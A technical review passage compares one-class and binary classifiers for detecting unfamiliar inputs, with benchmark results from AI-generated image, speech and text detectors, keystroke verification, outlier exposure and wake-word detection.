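After filtering out coarse detail and averaging the frequency content over 2,000 images, the researchers found a regular repeating pattern in fakes from some GANs that diffusion images and real photographs lacked. The researchers hypothesise that looking for this pattern was enough to separate the training classes, so the network did not need to learn what real images have in common. That would explain why the detector caught more than half the fakes from other GANs and almost none from diffusion models.

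In the solvent experiments, which class the classifier put sugars in depended on the details of the data and the method. The result was more predictable here because one class had an easily recognised mark, so the classifier put unfamiliar images without that mark in the other class.

Ojha and colleagues addressed this by using features from CLIP, a network already trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, instead of learning features for this task. They left CLIP unchanged. It turned each image into 768 numbers, which a simple classifier took as input. One version of the classifier gave a new image the label of the nearest training images, and another fitted a single linear layer. Both still used only ProGAN's fakes for training. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

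| Method | GauGAN | Latent diffusion | Guided diffusion | DALL-E | Average of 19 test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard detector | 79.3 | 51.3 | 51.9 | 52.3 | 64.7 |
| Standard detector, best threshold for each test set | 93.5 | 63.2 | 65.2 | 60.1 | 76.3 |
| CLIP network, retrained for the task | 66.8 | 50.7 | 50.7 | 53.2 | 60.6 |
| Fixed CLIP features, nearest neighbour | 97.1 | 91.3 | 71.1 | 81.5 | 84.3 |
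| Fixed CLIP features, linear layer | 99.5 | 94.2 | 70.0 | 86.8 | 81.4 |

The third row shows that the same CLIP network did no better than the standard detector when the researchers let its features adapt to ProGAN, so the benefit came from keeping the features fixed. CLIP's features describe many aspects of an image, and with the features fixed, training on one generator couldn't remove those that weren't needed to detect ProGAN. The choice of pretrained network also mattered, as features from networks trained on ImageNet, a smaller labelled collection, worked much less well.

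The second row shows that a bad threshold was only part of the problem. Even with the best threshold for each test set, tuned on that test set itself, the standard detector was far less accurate than the fixed features on diffusion images. But the standard detector did better on two older synthesis methods, CRN and IMLE, scoring 88% and 94% against 69% and 79% for nearest neighbour with fixed features.

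Both new classifiers are ordinary binary ones, and neither learns a closed boundary around real images. They improve on the standard detector because their features are more general.

### Image detectors in 2025 and 2026

*When Detectors Forget Forensics* (2026) reports that a binary detector whose only training fakes came from ProGAN averaged 97.3% accuracy on Ojha and colleagues' benchmark, compared with 94.6% for the best earlier method. Binary detectors therefore don't inevitably fail on unseen generators.

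Detectors do worse on harder tests such as Chameleon, whose fakes are all ones that people found convincing. *SimLBR* (Dhakal, Khanal and colleagues, 2026) quotes accuracies between 54% and 63% for ten earlier detectors. A detector that called every image real would score about 57%, and most of the ten called nearly every image real. One exception, the CLIP-based detector from Ojha's group, caught 75% of the fakes when trained on images from a diffusion model, but it misjudged most of the real images.

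Dhakal and colleagues try to reverse the default so that anything unfamiliar counts as fake. They also start from a fixed pretrained network, DINOv3, and train a small classifier on its features. Instead of showing the classifier pure fakes, they blend the features of a real image (L_R) and a fake one (L_F):

L = α·L_R + (1 − α)·L_F, with α chosen at random between 0.5 and 0.8

and label the result fake. A blend is thus between 50% and 80% real. To reject it, the classifier must put its boundary close to the real images. Unlike the same-class blends in the solvent experiments, these put negatives right next to the targets.

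Dhakal and colleagues trained the same classifier with and without blending. The results on Chameleon depended heavily on where the training fakes came from.

| Training fakes | Blending | Fakes detected | Real images accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProGAN | No | 7.2 | 99.0 | 59.7 |
| ProGAN | Yes | 75.8 | 90.7 | 84.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | No | 89.0 | 86.9 | 87.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Yes | 93.0 | 80.1 | 85.6 |

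Blending greatly improved the detector trained on ProGAN. The detector trained on Stable Diffusion was already good, and blending made it slightly less accurate overall, because accuracy rose four points on fakes but fell nearly seven on real images. Tightening the boundary helps when the new fakes are very unlike the training fakes, but otherwise it mostly rejects more real images. Blending gave no overall benefit with features from an older network, DINOv2.

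The method's strength is consistency. On a benchmark of 16 generators, its average accuracy of 88.4% ranked third, behind the leader's 92.8%, but its accuracy on each generator was at least 75%. Dhakal and colleagues argue that the lowest score is a better guide to performance on a future generator than the average. Even the lowest score is optimistic, as they acknowledge, because a future generator could be harder to detect than any in the test.

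Some detectors do badly on new generators because their threshold is badly set. *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* (2026) adjusts existing binary detectors using about 100 images from the new test data. For one detector, average accuracy over eight generators rose from 91.4% to 96.6% with labelled images and to 96.3% with unlabelled ones. On the generator where it had done worst, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 96.6%. The detector had evidently ranked most of those images correctly but put the threshold in the wrong place. Ojha and colleagues found that even the best threshold didn't help enough, but their detector was older and ranked diffusion images much less well. Calibration also requires images from the new generator, which the operator may not have when the generator first appears.

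Newer generators still cause large failures. *SciFigDetect* (2026) tests detectors on scientific figures made by two recent families of generator, GPT and Banana. On average, detectors trained on one family did much better on it than on the other. One detector correctly classified 98.2% of real figures and 95.1% of GPT figures, but only 11.6% of Banana figures.

Retraining on the new fakes helps with those fakes and can damage the rest. *Fully AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025) describes the period before retraining as a window of vulnerability, and notes that a detector retrained on one diffusion model may still miss fakes from GANs or even from other diffusion models. *Can Current Detectors Catch Face-to-Voice Deepfake Attacks?* (2025) reports the same problem in speech. Its test case is FOICE, a system that produces a plausible voice from a photograph of a face. Existing detectors failed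 on its output, and fine-tuning quickly corrected this, but the fine-tuned detectors could then do much worse on another unseen synthesiser, SpeechT5. (Training on fakes from many generators at once is a different remedy, which belongs with the experiments on varied negatives.)

### Detectors trained on genuine media alone

OC-Softmax and SimLBR use fakes to place the boundary. Training without fakes is harder. In 2013, Alegre and colleagues trained a one-class support vector machine on genuine speech only, but they still needed fakes to tune it, according to the 2026 survey of speech generation. In *One-Class Knowledge Distillation for Spoofing Speech Detection* (2023), Lu, Zhang and colleagues call training on genuine speech alone "challenging" and use a second network, a teacher, to guide the one-class model.

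The most direct recent comparison goes against one-class training. Niekurzak, Kozuch and colleagues (2026), in *When Normality Shifts*, built two detectors on WavLM, a large network pretrained on speech, whose features they kept fixed. The first used only the 2,580 genuine training recordings from ASVspoof 2019. For each of four layers of WavLM, it summarises a recording as a vector z and computes the Mahalanobis distance

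d(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

where μ is the average of the genuine recordings and Σ describes how they vary. A deviation counts for more in directions where genuine speech varies little. If genuine speech has a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another, a deviation of 0.5 adds a distance of 0.5 in the first and 5 in the second. The detector puts the four distances on a common scale and averages them. The researchers used no fakes for any setting, including the threshold.

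The second detector was trained on both genuine speech and fakes, and had an extra network on top of WavLM. Its loss, a form of OC-Softmax, also encouraged a tight region of genuine speech. The comparison therefore mainly tests whether training on fakes helps, although the extra network may account for some of the difference.

| Measure | Genuine speech only | Genuine and fake speech |
|---|---|---|
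| 2019 data: equal error rate | 8.45% | 7.86% |
| 2019 data: AUROC | 0.966 | 0.941 |
| 2019 data: fakes caught at 5% false alarms | 88.7% | 89.0% |
| 2021 data: equal error rate | 22.12% | 14.94% |
| 2021 data: AUROC | 0.845 | 0.914 |
| 2021 data: fakes caught at 5% false alarms | 15.2% | 58.6% |

A false alarm here is a genuine recording that the detector labels fake. On the 2019 evaluation data, whose attacks are mostly new, the two detectors performed nearly equally, and the one trained only on genuine speech had the higher AUROC. This supports the idea that a model of genuine speech alone can catch unfamiliar fakes. The result also depended on the choice of one-class method. With the same WavLM features, a one-class support vector machine had an equal error rate of 15.5%, compared with 21.4% for a nearest-neighbour rule.

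The result changed on ASVspoof 2021 data, which has newer generators, different source recordings and lossy compression. Both detectors became worse, but the genuine-only one worsened by almost twice as much. Its threshold was set to reject 1% of genuine recordings, and it rejected 0.6% of them in the 2019 evaluation and 20.2% in the 2021 data. The genuine recordings had changed along with the fakes, and the model of 2019 speech treated many of the new genuine recordings as abnormal.

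Moving the threshold couldn't fix this. Niekurzak and colleagues re-estimated it from unlabelled 2021 recordings, and also set it using the labelled genuine ones. Either way, false alarms returned to about 1%, but the genuine-only detector caught only about 1.5% of fakes. At the same false-alarm rate, the detector trained on fakes caught 16%, which is also poor. For the hardest of the 110 synthesis systems, the genuine-only detector's AUROC was below 0.5, meaning it tended to rate those fakes as more normal than genuine speech.

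The 2021 data introduced new source recordings, compression and generators together, so the researchers can't separate their effects. Compression format probably doesn't fully explain the false alarms, since their rate was at least 18.5% for every format they report. The usual argument for one-class methods assumes that the target class stays the same while the negatives change, but this test combined negative outliers with concept drift in the target class.

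Detector benchmarks may have hidden this problem. Kwok, Yip and colleagues (2025), in *Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems*, complain that most test collections have a narrow range of genuine speech, often clean recordings of people reading aloud. They instead tested more than 150 synthesisers against nine types of genuine speech. Truong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *QAMO*, similarly criticise one-class detectors that summarise genuine speech by a single centre, and give their model several centres for different levels of recording quality. But when Niekurzak and colleagues replaced one centre with eight in a simpler distance-based detector, the equal error rate on the 2019 data fell only from 16.5% to 15.7%.

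Results on images are similar. Dhakal and colleagues trained a one-class support vector machine on the DINOv3 features of real images and searched for its best setting. It did substantially worse than SimLBR on both benchmarks, although both methods used the same features. Their explanation is that modern fakes lie close to real images in this feature space, so a boundary that encloses the real images also encloses many fakes. A classifier trained on known fakes can learn which small differences matter, which it can't learn from real images alone.

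Some image detectors train without AI-generated images but still use a kind of negative. *CLIP-Flow* (2025) trains a model to give a low likelihood to simple artificial "proxy" images. Its mean average precision, a summary of precision and recall across test sets, was 93.85%. According to the paper, an earlier method called OnlyReal is, despite its name, a binary classifier that can't train on a single class. In Steinwart and colleagues' terms, methods that train on proxies choose a background distribution, and they work to the extent that generated images resemble the proxies.

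### Human writing as the outlier

So far the target class has been genuine media. In *Human Texts Are Outliers*, Zeng, Tang and colleagues (2025) instead make machine-written text the target class and treat human writing as the outlier. They argue that people write in too many styles and on too many subjects for any sample to represent them all, while machine text comes from a limited family of models with shared statistical patterns.

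They support this by measuring distances between embeddings of texts. On one data set, the average distance was 0.30 between two machine texts and 0.47 between two human texts. On another, which included texts altered to evade detection, the figures were 0.19 and 0.87. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the embeddings came from a network trained with a contrastive loss, which pulls some texts together and pushes others apart. If that training used the labels "human" and "machine", the training itself may have caused some of the difference.

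Their theoretical argument concerns a binary classifier trained on a narrow sample of human text. Let q be the share of human texts and D the χ² divergence, which measures how far the sample's distribution is from that of all human writing. They prove that when D is large, there is a classifier whose training loss is within Δ of the best possible, but whose loss on all human writing exceeds the best possible by more than 0.9·q·(D + 1)·Δ. With q = 0.5 and D = 99, the excess is more than 45 times Δ. The theorem shows that such a classifier exists, but not that training would find it or that a one-class method would avoid the problem.

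The experiments are more persuasive. Zeng and colleagues tried three losses on top of a pretrained language network. The simplest, DeepSVDD, is a neural version of the sphere method described earlier. It moves the embeddings of machine texts towards a fixed centre c by minimising

(1/N) · Σᵢ ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖²

where φ(xᵢ) is the embedding of text i, and it labels a text human if its embedding is too far from c. They compared this with an ordinary two-class output on three collections. The last three columns give the share of human texts that each method mislabels when its threshold catches 95% of machine texts.

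| Method | AUROC, DeepFake | AUROC, M4 | AUROC, RAID | Human texts mislabelled, DeepFake | M4 | RAID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-class output | 0.890 | 0.846 | 0.845 | 75.8% | 83.2% | 83.5% |
| DeepSVDD | 0.983 | 0.964 | 0.947 | 8.9% | 18.2% | 38.3% |

DeepFake covers 27 language models and ten subject areas, M4 covers several languages, and RAID includes texts altered to evade detection. The one-class loss did much better on all three. These results call for some caution because the paper's text and tables give different figures for several competing methods. For example, FastDetectGPT's AUROC on DeepFake is 0.783 in one place and 0.603 in another.

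Like OC-Softmax, the method trains on both classes. Zeng and colleagues add a contrastive loss that uses both human and machine texts, so the results don't show how well a model trained only on machine text would work.

When machine text is the target class, the detector also labels anything unfamiliar as human. Ojha and colleagues found the same arrangement in their failing image detector, but here it is deliberate. Such a detector should cope well with new kinds of human writing and less well with new language models, and DeepSVDD's results fit this expectation. Its AUROC was 0.979 on unseen subject areas and 0.934 on unseen models. At the threshold that caught 95% of machine texts, it mislabelled 10.2% of human texts in the test on unseen subject areas and 25.8% in the test on unseen models. It still clearly beat DeTeCtive, the strongest earlier trained detector in the comparison, whose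 AUROC on unseen models was 0.843.

### Which class to model

A compact class is easier to enclose, which often favours modelling the fakes. Zeng and colleagues found machine text less varied than human text, and ProGAN's images formed a much tighter cluster than real ones. But the modelled class also has to stay the same after training, and Dhakal and colleagues prefer to model real images because cameras change more slowly than generators. For speech, the 2021 test showed that genuine recordings can also change enough to ruin a detector. The more compact class may therefore not be the more stable one, and either could change after training.

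Researchers still disagree about how to detect generated images. In *Stay-Positive*, Sundara Rajan and Lee (2025) argue for the opposite of SimLBR, although Lee also co-wrote the paper that identified the sink class. They want a detector to look only for marks of the generator of interest and to call an image real if it finds none. They retrain the last layer so that features associated with real images can't lower the score for "fake". This prevents the detector from accepting a fake because it shares some irrelevant property with the real training images. The method suits someone who wants to catch a known generator, but it offers no protection against a new one that leaves different marks. In *Leveraging Arbitrary Data Sources for AI-Generated Image Detection Without Sacrificing Generalization*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a method that can build its feature space from either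 real images alone or generated images alone before it sets the boundary.

The harm done by each kind of mistake matters as well. A bank that checks voices may prefer to reject anything unfamiliar, because a customer with a new phone can prove who they are another way. A teacher who checks essays has more reason to fear making a false accusation. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 essays are machine-written and that the error rates on the DeepFake collection apply. With its threshold set to catch 95% of machine texts, DeepSVDD would flag about 48 of the 50, along with about 85 of the 950 human essays, so nearly two thirds of the flagged essays would be human-written. The two-class output would flag about 720 human essays to catch the same number of machine-written ones.

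## When varied negative examples make the binary classifier the better choice

On the 2021 speech recordings, the detector trained on fakes caught far more new fakes than the one trained only on genuine speech. Known negatives can therefore help a classifier reject unknown ones, and how much they help depends largely on how varied they are. If they are varied enough, an ordinary binary classifier can reject unfamiliar inputs better than a method designed for that purpose.

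### Holding out a whole class

Typist verification uses keystroke rhythm to check whether the person at a keyboard is still the person who logged in. Because the system must reject attackers whose typing it has never recorded, a one-class classifier trained on the authorised user seems suitable, but developers may also have typing samples from other people. Hempstalk and Frank (2008), in *Discriminating Against New Classes*, asked when such samples make a two-class or multi-class model the better choice.

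Ordinary cross-validation can't answer this. It divides all the examples at random into, say, ten groups and tests on each group a classifier trained on the other nine. With samples from 20 typists, all 20 would normally appear in training, so the classifier would never meet a stranger. Hempstalk and Frank adapted the procedure to keep whole classes out of training. With the 20 typists it would work like this:

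1. Choose a target, typist A, and someone to play the attacker, typist B.
2. Set aside all of B's samples and some of A's for testing.
3. Train the one-class model on A's remaining samples. Train the two-class model on the same samples plus those of the other 18 typists, all labelled "not A". A multi-class model keeps a separate label for each typist.
4. Test every model on the samples set aside.
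5. Repeat with each of the other typists as the attacker.

Hempstalk and Frank found that two-class and multi-class models became preferable to one-class models once there were enough non-target classes. All the models used naïve Bayes, which estimates how each measurement is distributed within a class and combines the results as if the measurements were independent. The one-class model used only the target's distribution, while the others compared it with the distributions of the known negatives. Because the models were otherwise so alike, the comparison mainly shows the effect of using known negatives.

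The one-dimensional example from earlier suggests why the number of negative classes matters. With targets centred on 0 and negatives on 4, the best two-class rule accepted everything below 2, including an input at −10. It would still accept that input after training on a thousand more negatives around 4. But if a second class of negatives centred on −4 is added, with targets making up half of the examples and each negative class a quarter, the best rule accepts only inputs between about −2.17 and 2.17. It then rejects the input at −10, although there are still practically no training examples there.

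With more measurements, it takes more negative classes to surround the targets. If all classes have the same spread in every direction, each negative class cuts off one side of the space with a flat boundary. Enclosing the targets in n dimensions then takes at least n + 1 negative classes on different sides of them, as with the half-spaces described earlier. Real data usually vary in far fewer directions than they have measurements, so the number needed in practice may be much smaller than n + 1.

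The same reasoning applies to synthetic media, where each generator produces its own class of negatives. The standard image detector in the previous section was trained on many fakes, all from ProGAN, and missed nearly every diffusion image. Training on fakes from many generators should help more than adding fakes from one, although a new generator could still leave marks unlike any in the training data.

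Even so, Hempstalk (2009), in *Continuous Typist Verification using Machine Learning*, chose one-class methods for the typing system itself. Her best one was about as accurate as the best existing methods, cut decision time from minutes to seconds, and needed no typing samples from other users. An organisation that would rather not collect and share keystroke records may value not needing those samples more than a small gain in accuracy.

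### How few negatives are too few

A binary classifier also needs enough examples of the kinds of negatives it is trained on. Bellinger, Sharma and Japkowicz (2012), in *One-Class versus Binary Classification*, kept the number of targets fixed and removed negatives in equal steps. They compared four binary methods (a neural network, a decision tree, a support vector machine and nearest neighbour) with two one-class methods. One was an autoencoder. The other, which Hempstalk helped develop, roughly estimates the target distribution, generates artificial examples from it, and trains a classifier to tell them from real targets.

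They scored each classifier by the geometric mean of its accuracy on targets and its accuracy on negatives. A classifier that accepts everything scores 0, because it gets every negative wrong. One that recognises 95% of targets but only 40% of negatives scores √(0.95 × 0.40), or about 0.62, however rare the negatives are.

The binary methods' performance declined on all seven real data sets and on two artificial ones. The table shows roughly how many negatives were left when the decline began on the real data, calculated from the published ratios.

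| Data set | Targets | Negatives at the start | Negatives left when the decline began | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 500 | 268 | 134 | 50% |
| Heart disease | 150 | 120 | 60 | 50% |
| Hepatitis | 123 | 32 | 19 | 41% |
| Ionosphere (radar) | 225 | 126 | 75 | 40% |
| Thyroid disease | 3,541 | 231 | 96 | 58% |
| Sonar | 111 | 97 | 38 | 61% |
| Breast cancer | 357 | 212 | 74 | 65% |

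The binary classifier began to get worse at 2.5 targets per negative on the heart data and at 37 on the thyroid data. The share of negatives removed by that point varied much less, between 40% and 65%. Losing half of its negatives seems to make a classifier worse whatever the original ratio was.

One-class methods became better only after these points. Bellinger and colleagues report that binary methods generally fell below them only when the imbalance was extreme. By their formula, the smallest sets had about 2 to 15 negatives. With ten-fold cross-validation, many test groups would contain one negative or none, so the results at that end are noisy.

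The one-class methods remained fairly stable, as expected of methods fitted only to targets. They did get some help from negatives, though. The autoencoder used training negatives to set its threshold, and on the real data sets the experimenters chose the narrow-layer size that gave the best results.

Engineers can correct part of the binary methods' decline. When negatives are rare in training, a classifier becomes biased towards accepting inputs. Giving the rare examples more weight can counter this, as can resampling, for example by repeating rare examples or dropping common ones. Bellinger, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *Sampling a Longer Life*, found that resampling gave binary classifiers an edge over one-class methods on complex data. One-class methods were a good choice for simpler data in which the examples tend to form a single cluster. Overlap between the classes affected all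 the methods more evenly.

The 2012 experiment tested the effect of scarce negatives, not unfamiliar ones, since its test negatives were of the same kinds as its training negatives. The outlier share π was therefore 0, and the results measure A, the accuracy on familiar inputs. Hempstalk and Frank's results on held-out classes are a better guide to R, the outlier rejection rate.

### Outlier exposure

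Varied negatives are easy to find for photographs. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2019), Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich proposed training a detector with a large collection of unrelated data as examples of outliers. This significantly improved the detection of anomalies in images and text, including kinds absent from the extra data.

Adding these outliers to a one-class method seemed natural because the method would still draw a closed boundary if the outliers were unrepresentative. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection*, tested whether an ordinary binary classifier would do as well. Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022), in *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, extended the experiments to more data sets and stronger competing methods.

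Both studies mainly use "one versus rest" tests. One class of a labelled collection, such as the aeroplanes in CIFAR-10, is the target, and the other classes are the negatives. Training uses images of the target class and exposure images, but no images from the other test classes. The researchers repeat this with each class as the target and average the AUROC. For CIFAR-10, the exposure images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web. For a set of 30 ImageNet classes, they came from categories in the larger ImageNet-22K collection that are not in the usual 1,000-class version.

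The one-class competitor that uses outliers is the hypersphere classifier. An ordinary classifier ends with a flat boundary in the space of the network's features. The hypersphere classifier instead takes exp(−‖φ(x)‖²) as the probability that x is a target, where φ(x) is the network's output. With yᵢ = 1 for a target and 0 for an outlier, it minimises

(1/N) · Σᵢ [ yᵢ·‖φ(xᵢ)‖² − (1 − yᵢ)·log(1 − exp(−‖φ(xᵢ)‖²)) ]

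This pulls targets towards the origin and pushes outliers away from it. As with OC-Softmax, distant outliers hardly affect the loss: one at a squared distance of 0.1 adds about 2.35, but one at 3 adds only about 0.05. The researchers got the best results with a slightly modified distance that grows less steeply. Without outliers, the formula reduces to DeepSVDD with its centre at the origin.

The table gives the AUROC with the full exposure sets. DeepSVDD and CSI train on targets alone. CSI trains a network to group mild alterations of a target image together and keep strong ones apart.

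| Data set | DeepSVDD | CSI | Hypersphere classifier with outliers | Ordinary classifier with outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.648 | 0.943 | 0.959 | 0.961 |
| ImageNet, 30 classes | 0.611 | 0.916 | 0.973 | 0.977 |
| Bird species | 0.590 | not tested | 0.832 | 0.841 |
| Textures | 0.568 | not tested | 0.727 | 0.733 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 0.863 | not tested | 0.873 | 0.864 |
| Digits (MNIST) | 0.976 | not tested | 0.982 | 0.984 |

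The ordinary classifier did at least as well as the hypersphere classifier on five of the six data sets, but the differences were tiny, so the closed boundary gave almost no benefit with this many outliers. On photographs, both classifiers clearly beat the methods trained without outliers.

The classifier also needed surprisingly few outliers. Ruff and colleagues report that with 128 random images as outliers, it was competitive on CIFAR-10 with the best methods that used no outliers. On ImageNet, 64 were enough to beat every earlier method, with or without outliers, the best of which had an AUROC of 0.857. CSI later reached 0.916, and Liznerski and colleagues found that the classifier needed about 256 outliers to beat it.

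Performance also improved as the exposure images covered more classes. But outliers from a single class already worked fairly well, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that negatives must surround the targets. Ruff and colleagues suggest that one photograph has useful features at many scales, from fine texture to overall layout, and so provides many examples of what the target is not.

To test this, they blurred the exposure images, which removes fine detail. With 64 outliers on ImageNet, even slight blurring made the AUROC fall sharply, and with enough blurring the hypersphere classifier overtook the ordinary one. This fits their explanation, but because only the outliers were blurred, a network could also have learned to reject blurred images and accept sharp ones, much as the earlier image detector learned to detect ProGAN's marks. It would then accept sharp test anomalies whatever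 they showed. Blurring the targets as well would help separate the two explanations.

### When one-class methods still win

With very few outliers, the hypersphere classifier did better. The ordinary classifier needed 8 outliers to overtake it on CIFAR-10, and about 32 on ImageNet and the bird species. On digits and clothing, the hypersphere classifier worked well with one outlier, while the ordinary classifier needed many more. These images are small and simple, and methods that use no outliers already handle them fairly well.

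Both methods need more outlier images for strong results when the target class is varied. Liznerski and colleagues found this when they reversed the usual test, making one class the anomaly and combining all the others into the target class. The ordinary classifier again did best with the full set of outlier images.

They also searched for the best and worst single image to use as the only outlier. An evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies its most successful candidates, chose images by the AUROC they produced on the test set.

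| Only outlier used | Hypersphere, CIFAR-10 | Ordinary, CIFAR-10 | Hypersphere, ImageNet (10 classes) | Ordinary, ImageNet (10 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best image found | 0.777 | 0.699 | 0.793 | 0.755 |
| Worst image found | 0.433 | 0.316 | 0.392 | 0.263 |

The paper's headline figure of 0.793 thus comes from the one-class-style method, not the ordinary classifier. It shows how informative a single image can be, but nobody could find that image in practice without the test anomalies. For the hypersphere classifier, the best image worked about as well as 32 random ones.

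The hypersphere classifier did better than the ordinary one with both the best and the worst outlier images, and its results varied less. The gap between best and worst was 0.40 against 0.49 on ImageNet, and 0.34 against 0.38 on CIFAR-10. This gives only a little protection against a bad choice of outlier. With the worst image, both methods did worse than chance, and on CIFAR-10 the hypersphere classifier did far worse than DeepSVDD, which uses no outliers.

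The worst outliers often had colours similar to the targets'. Perhaps a network trained with a single negative example learns to reject the features that this image shares with the targets. Other researchers have found outliers close to the targets useful, such as SimLBR's blends of real and fake images, but their methods use many outliers.

### How unfamiliar the test images are

The exposure images include none of the test classes, but they come from much the same sources. CIFAR-10 is a labelled subset of the Tiny Images collection, and both ImageNet sets belong to one larger collection. A network that can tell aeroplanes from random web photographs has already learned most of what it needs to tell them from dogs, because the dog photographs are fairly similar to the web photographs it trained on.

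Outlier exposure can be seen as classification against a background distribution, here web photographs. It does well on these benchmarks because the test anomalies come from nearly the same distribution. A solvent classifier tested on sugar lacks this advantage because its known negatives were all solvents.

Liznerski and colleagues also tested less relevant exposure images, using MVTec-AD, a collection of photographs of manufactured objects such as screws and bottles in which the anomalies are defects. ImageNet images of cats and trucks contain little information about what a damaged screw looks like, and adding more of them hardly changed the results. The ordinary classifier had an AUROC of about 0.66 and the hypersphere classifier about 0.70, while a specialised method built on pretrained features reached about 0.99. More exposure images made little difference on textures either.

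Whether exposure works in practice therefore depends on whether the developer can sample from the source of future negatives. This seems realistic for typists, since both the attackers and the known negatives are other people typing. The Raman study described earlier comes close to this too, with ten classes of irrelevant chemicals as background examples. Sampling is much harder for manufacturing defects, because nobody has a large set of pictures covering every way a screw can be damaged.

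Pretrained networks make it even harder to say what counts as unfamiliar. Liznerski and colleagues used one such network, CLIP, without further training. For ships, for example, they measured whether an image matched "a photo of a ship" better than "a photo of something". The AUROC was 0.985 on CIFAR-10 and 0.999 on ImageNet, better than any method in the table above, but only 0.590 on digits. Training CLIP further on target and exposure images raised the AUROC on digits to 0.960.

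The researchers discuss whether using pretrained networks in such tests is fair, since the pretraining images may overlap with the test anomalies. CLIP's developers found that removing overlapping data made little difference on average. But a network trained on many other pictures of dogs can still recognise a dog in a new picture, so this finding doesn't show how CLIP would handle a kind of object missing from its training.

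### Generating negatives close to the targets

Random web images are usually quite different from the targets, but some applications mainly have to reject near misses. A voice assistant that wakes to the name "Marvin" shouldn't respond to "Marvelous" or "Martha". A binary classifier trained on ordinary speech may learn to detect only "Mar", because that is enough to separate its training examples.

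Goyal, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *DROCC*, address this by generating negatives near the targets. They assume that the training targets are spread densely over a thin surface in the space of inputs, so that most points more than a small distance r from a training target are not targets. Their method, DROCC, works as follows:

1. Take a training target and add a random displacement to it.
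2. Adjust the displacement over several steps so that the network becomes more confident that the displaced point is a target.
3. If the point is now closer than r to the original target, or further away than a preset multiple of r, move it back into that range.
4. Train the network to accept the original target and reject the displaced point.

The search finds points near the targets that the network wrongly accepts, and training then teaches the network to reject them. (ACET does something similar with noise images.) If r is too small, some of the generated points may be genuine targets, so the researchers give them less weight in training. If r is too large, the network may still accept negatives very close to the targets.

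DROCC trains on targets alone. An extended version, DROCC-LF, also uses a limited set of labelled negatives. With yᵢ = +1 for targets and −1 for negatives, it minimises

Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + c · Σⱼ max ℓ(f(x̃ⱼ), −1)

plus a penalty on large weights. The first sum covers all labelled examples, as in an ordinary binary classifier. The second covers the targets, and x̃ⱼ is the hardest generated negative near target j. The function ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer, and c sets how much the generated negatives count.

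DROCC-LF also changes how it measures distance. The squared distance between a target x and a generated point x̃ is

Σₖ σₖ · (x̃ₖ − xₖ)²

where σₖ is the size of the change in the network's output for a small change in measurement k. The labelled negatives help the network to learn which measurements matter. If σ is 1 for one measurement and 0.01 for another, a change of 1 adds 1 to the squared distance in the first case and 0.01 in the second. A point that differs from a target only in irrelevant measurements therefore counts as close to it, and the method doesn't train the network to reject it.

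In a test on artificial data, the targets formed a wave when plotted on two measurements, and eight other measurements contained only noise. DROCC learned an inaccurate boundary because it gave the noise as much weight as the two useful measurements, while DROCC-LF recovered the wave almost perfectly.

Goyal and colleagues then trained networks with the digit 0 as the target and 1 as the only negative. The test also included zeros with a random half of their pixels blanked out, which counted as negatives. The researchers set each method's threshold to accept at most 3% of negatives and measured recall, the share of genuine zeros still accepted. The competing methods included DeepSAD, which pulls targets towards a centre and pushes known negatives away from it, and DROCC-OE, which uses labelled and generated negatives but keeps the ordinary distance.

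| Method | Recall when at most 3% of negatives pass |
|---|---|
| Ordinary binary classifier | 54% |
| DeepSAD | 90.91% |
| DROCC-OE | 98.16% |
| DROCC-LF | 99.4% |

The binary classifier had to reject nearly half of the genuine zeros to keep out the negatives. It had probably learned features that distinguish a 0 from a 1, many of which remain in a half-blanked zero. Exposure images cover many kinds of object, whereas the 1s are a single kind of negative and give the classifier little information about damaged zeros.

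The test suits DROCC-LF unusually well because the negatives it generates, like the half-blanked zeros, are targets with many pixels changed. Counting these zeros as negatives is also a choice, since a post office might want its machines to read a partly erased zero. The thresholds depended on the test negatives, so the figures measure how well each method ranks inputs, not how it would perform with a threshold set beforehand.

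The wake-word test is more realistic. The targets were recordings of "Marvin", and the training negatives were recordings of 34 other words. For the test, the researchers added synthetic speech in various accents, with near misses such as "Mar", "Vin" and "Marvelous". When at most 3% or 5% of negatives could be accepted, DROCC-LF's recall was about ten percentage points higher than its competitors'. Results were similar when "Seven" was the target. Because the near misses were synthetic and the targets were human recordings, the networks might have used that difference as well as the words to tell them apart.

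Training on targets alone was not enough for this task. In a separate test with "Marvin" as the target, the original DROCC had an AUROC of only 0.70, though this was the best of five methods that used no labelled negatives. Like the two-step solvent classifier, DROCC-LF learns from known negatives and adds a second safeguard against unknown ones.

### Familiar and unfamiliar objects in drone detection

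A drone detector can be trained with birds and aeroplanes as negatives, but in use it may also encounter objects missing from its training data. In *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification*, Lau, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained detectors on 328 images of drones and 328 negatives, divided almost equally between birds, bald eagles and airliners. They tested the detectors on new images of these classes and on seven unfamiliar sets: vultures, airships, construction cranes and jeeps from ImageNet, and low-resolution aeroplanes, birds and trucks from CIFAR-10.

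The researchers built each detector by training a small network on top of a pretrained image network, which they left unchanged. They used three pretrained networks of different sizes. The small network had bump-shaped units, like the equality separators described earlier, and was designed to enclose the drone examples. The researchers measured the area under the precision-recall curve for drones against each kind of negative.

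The two larger networks scored 0.966 and 0.975 on birds from the training source, compared with 0.256 for random guessing. All three networks beat random guessing on every class, familiar or not, but scores were generally lower on the unfamiliar classes and varied more between runs.

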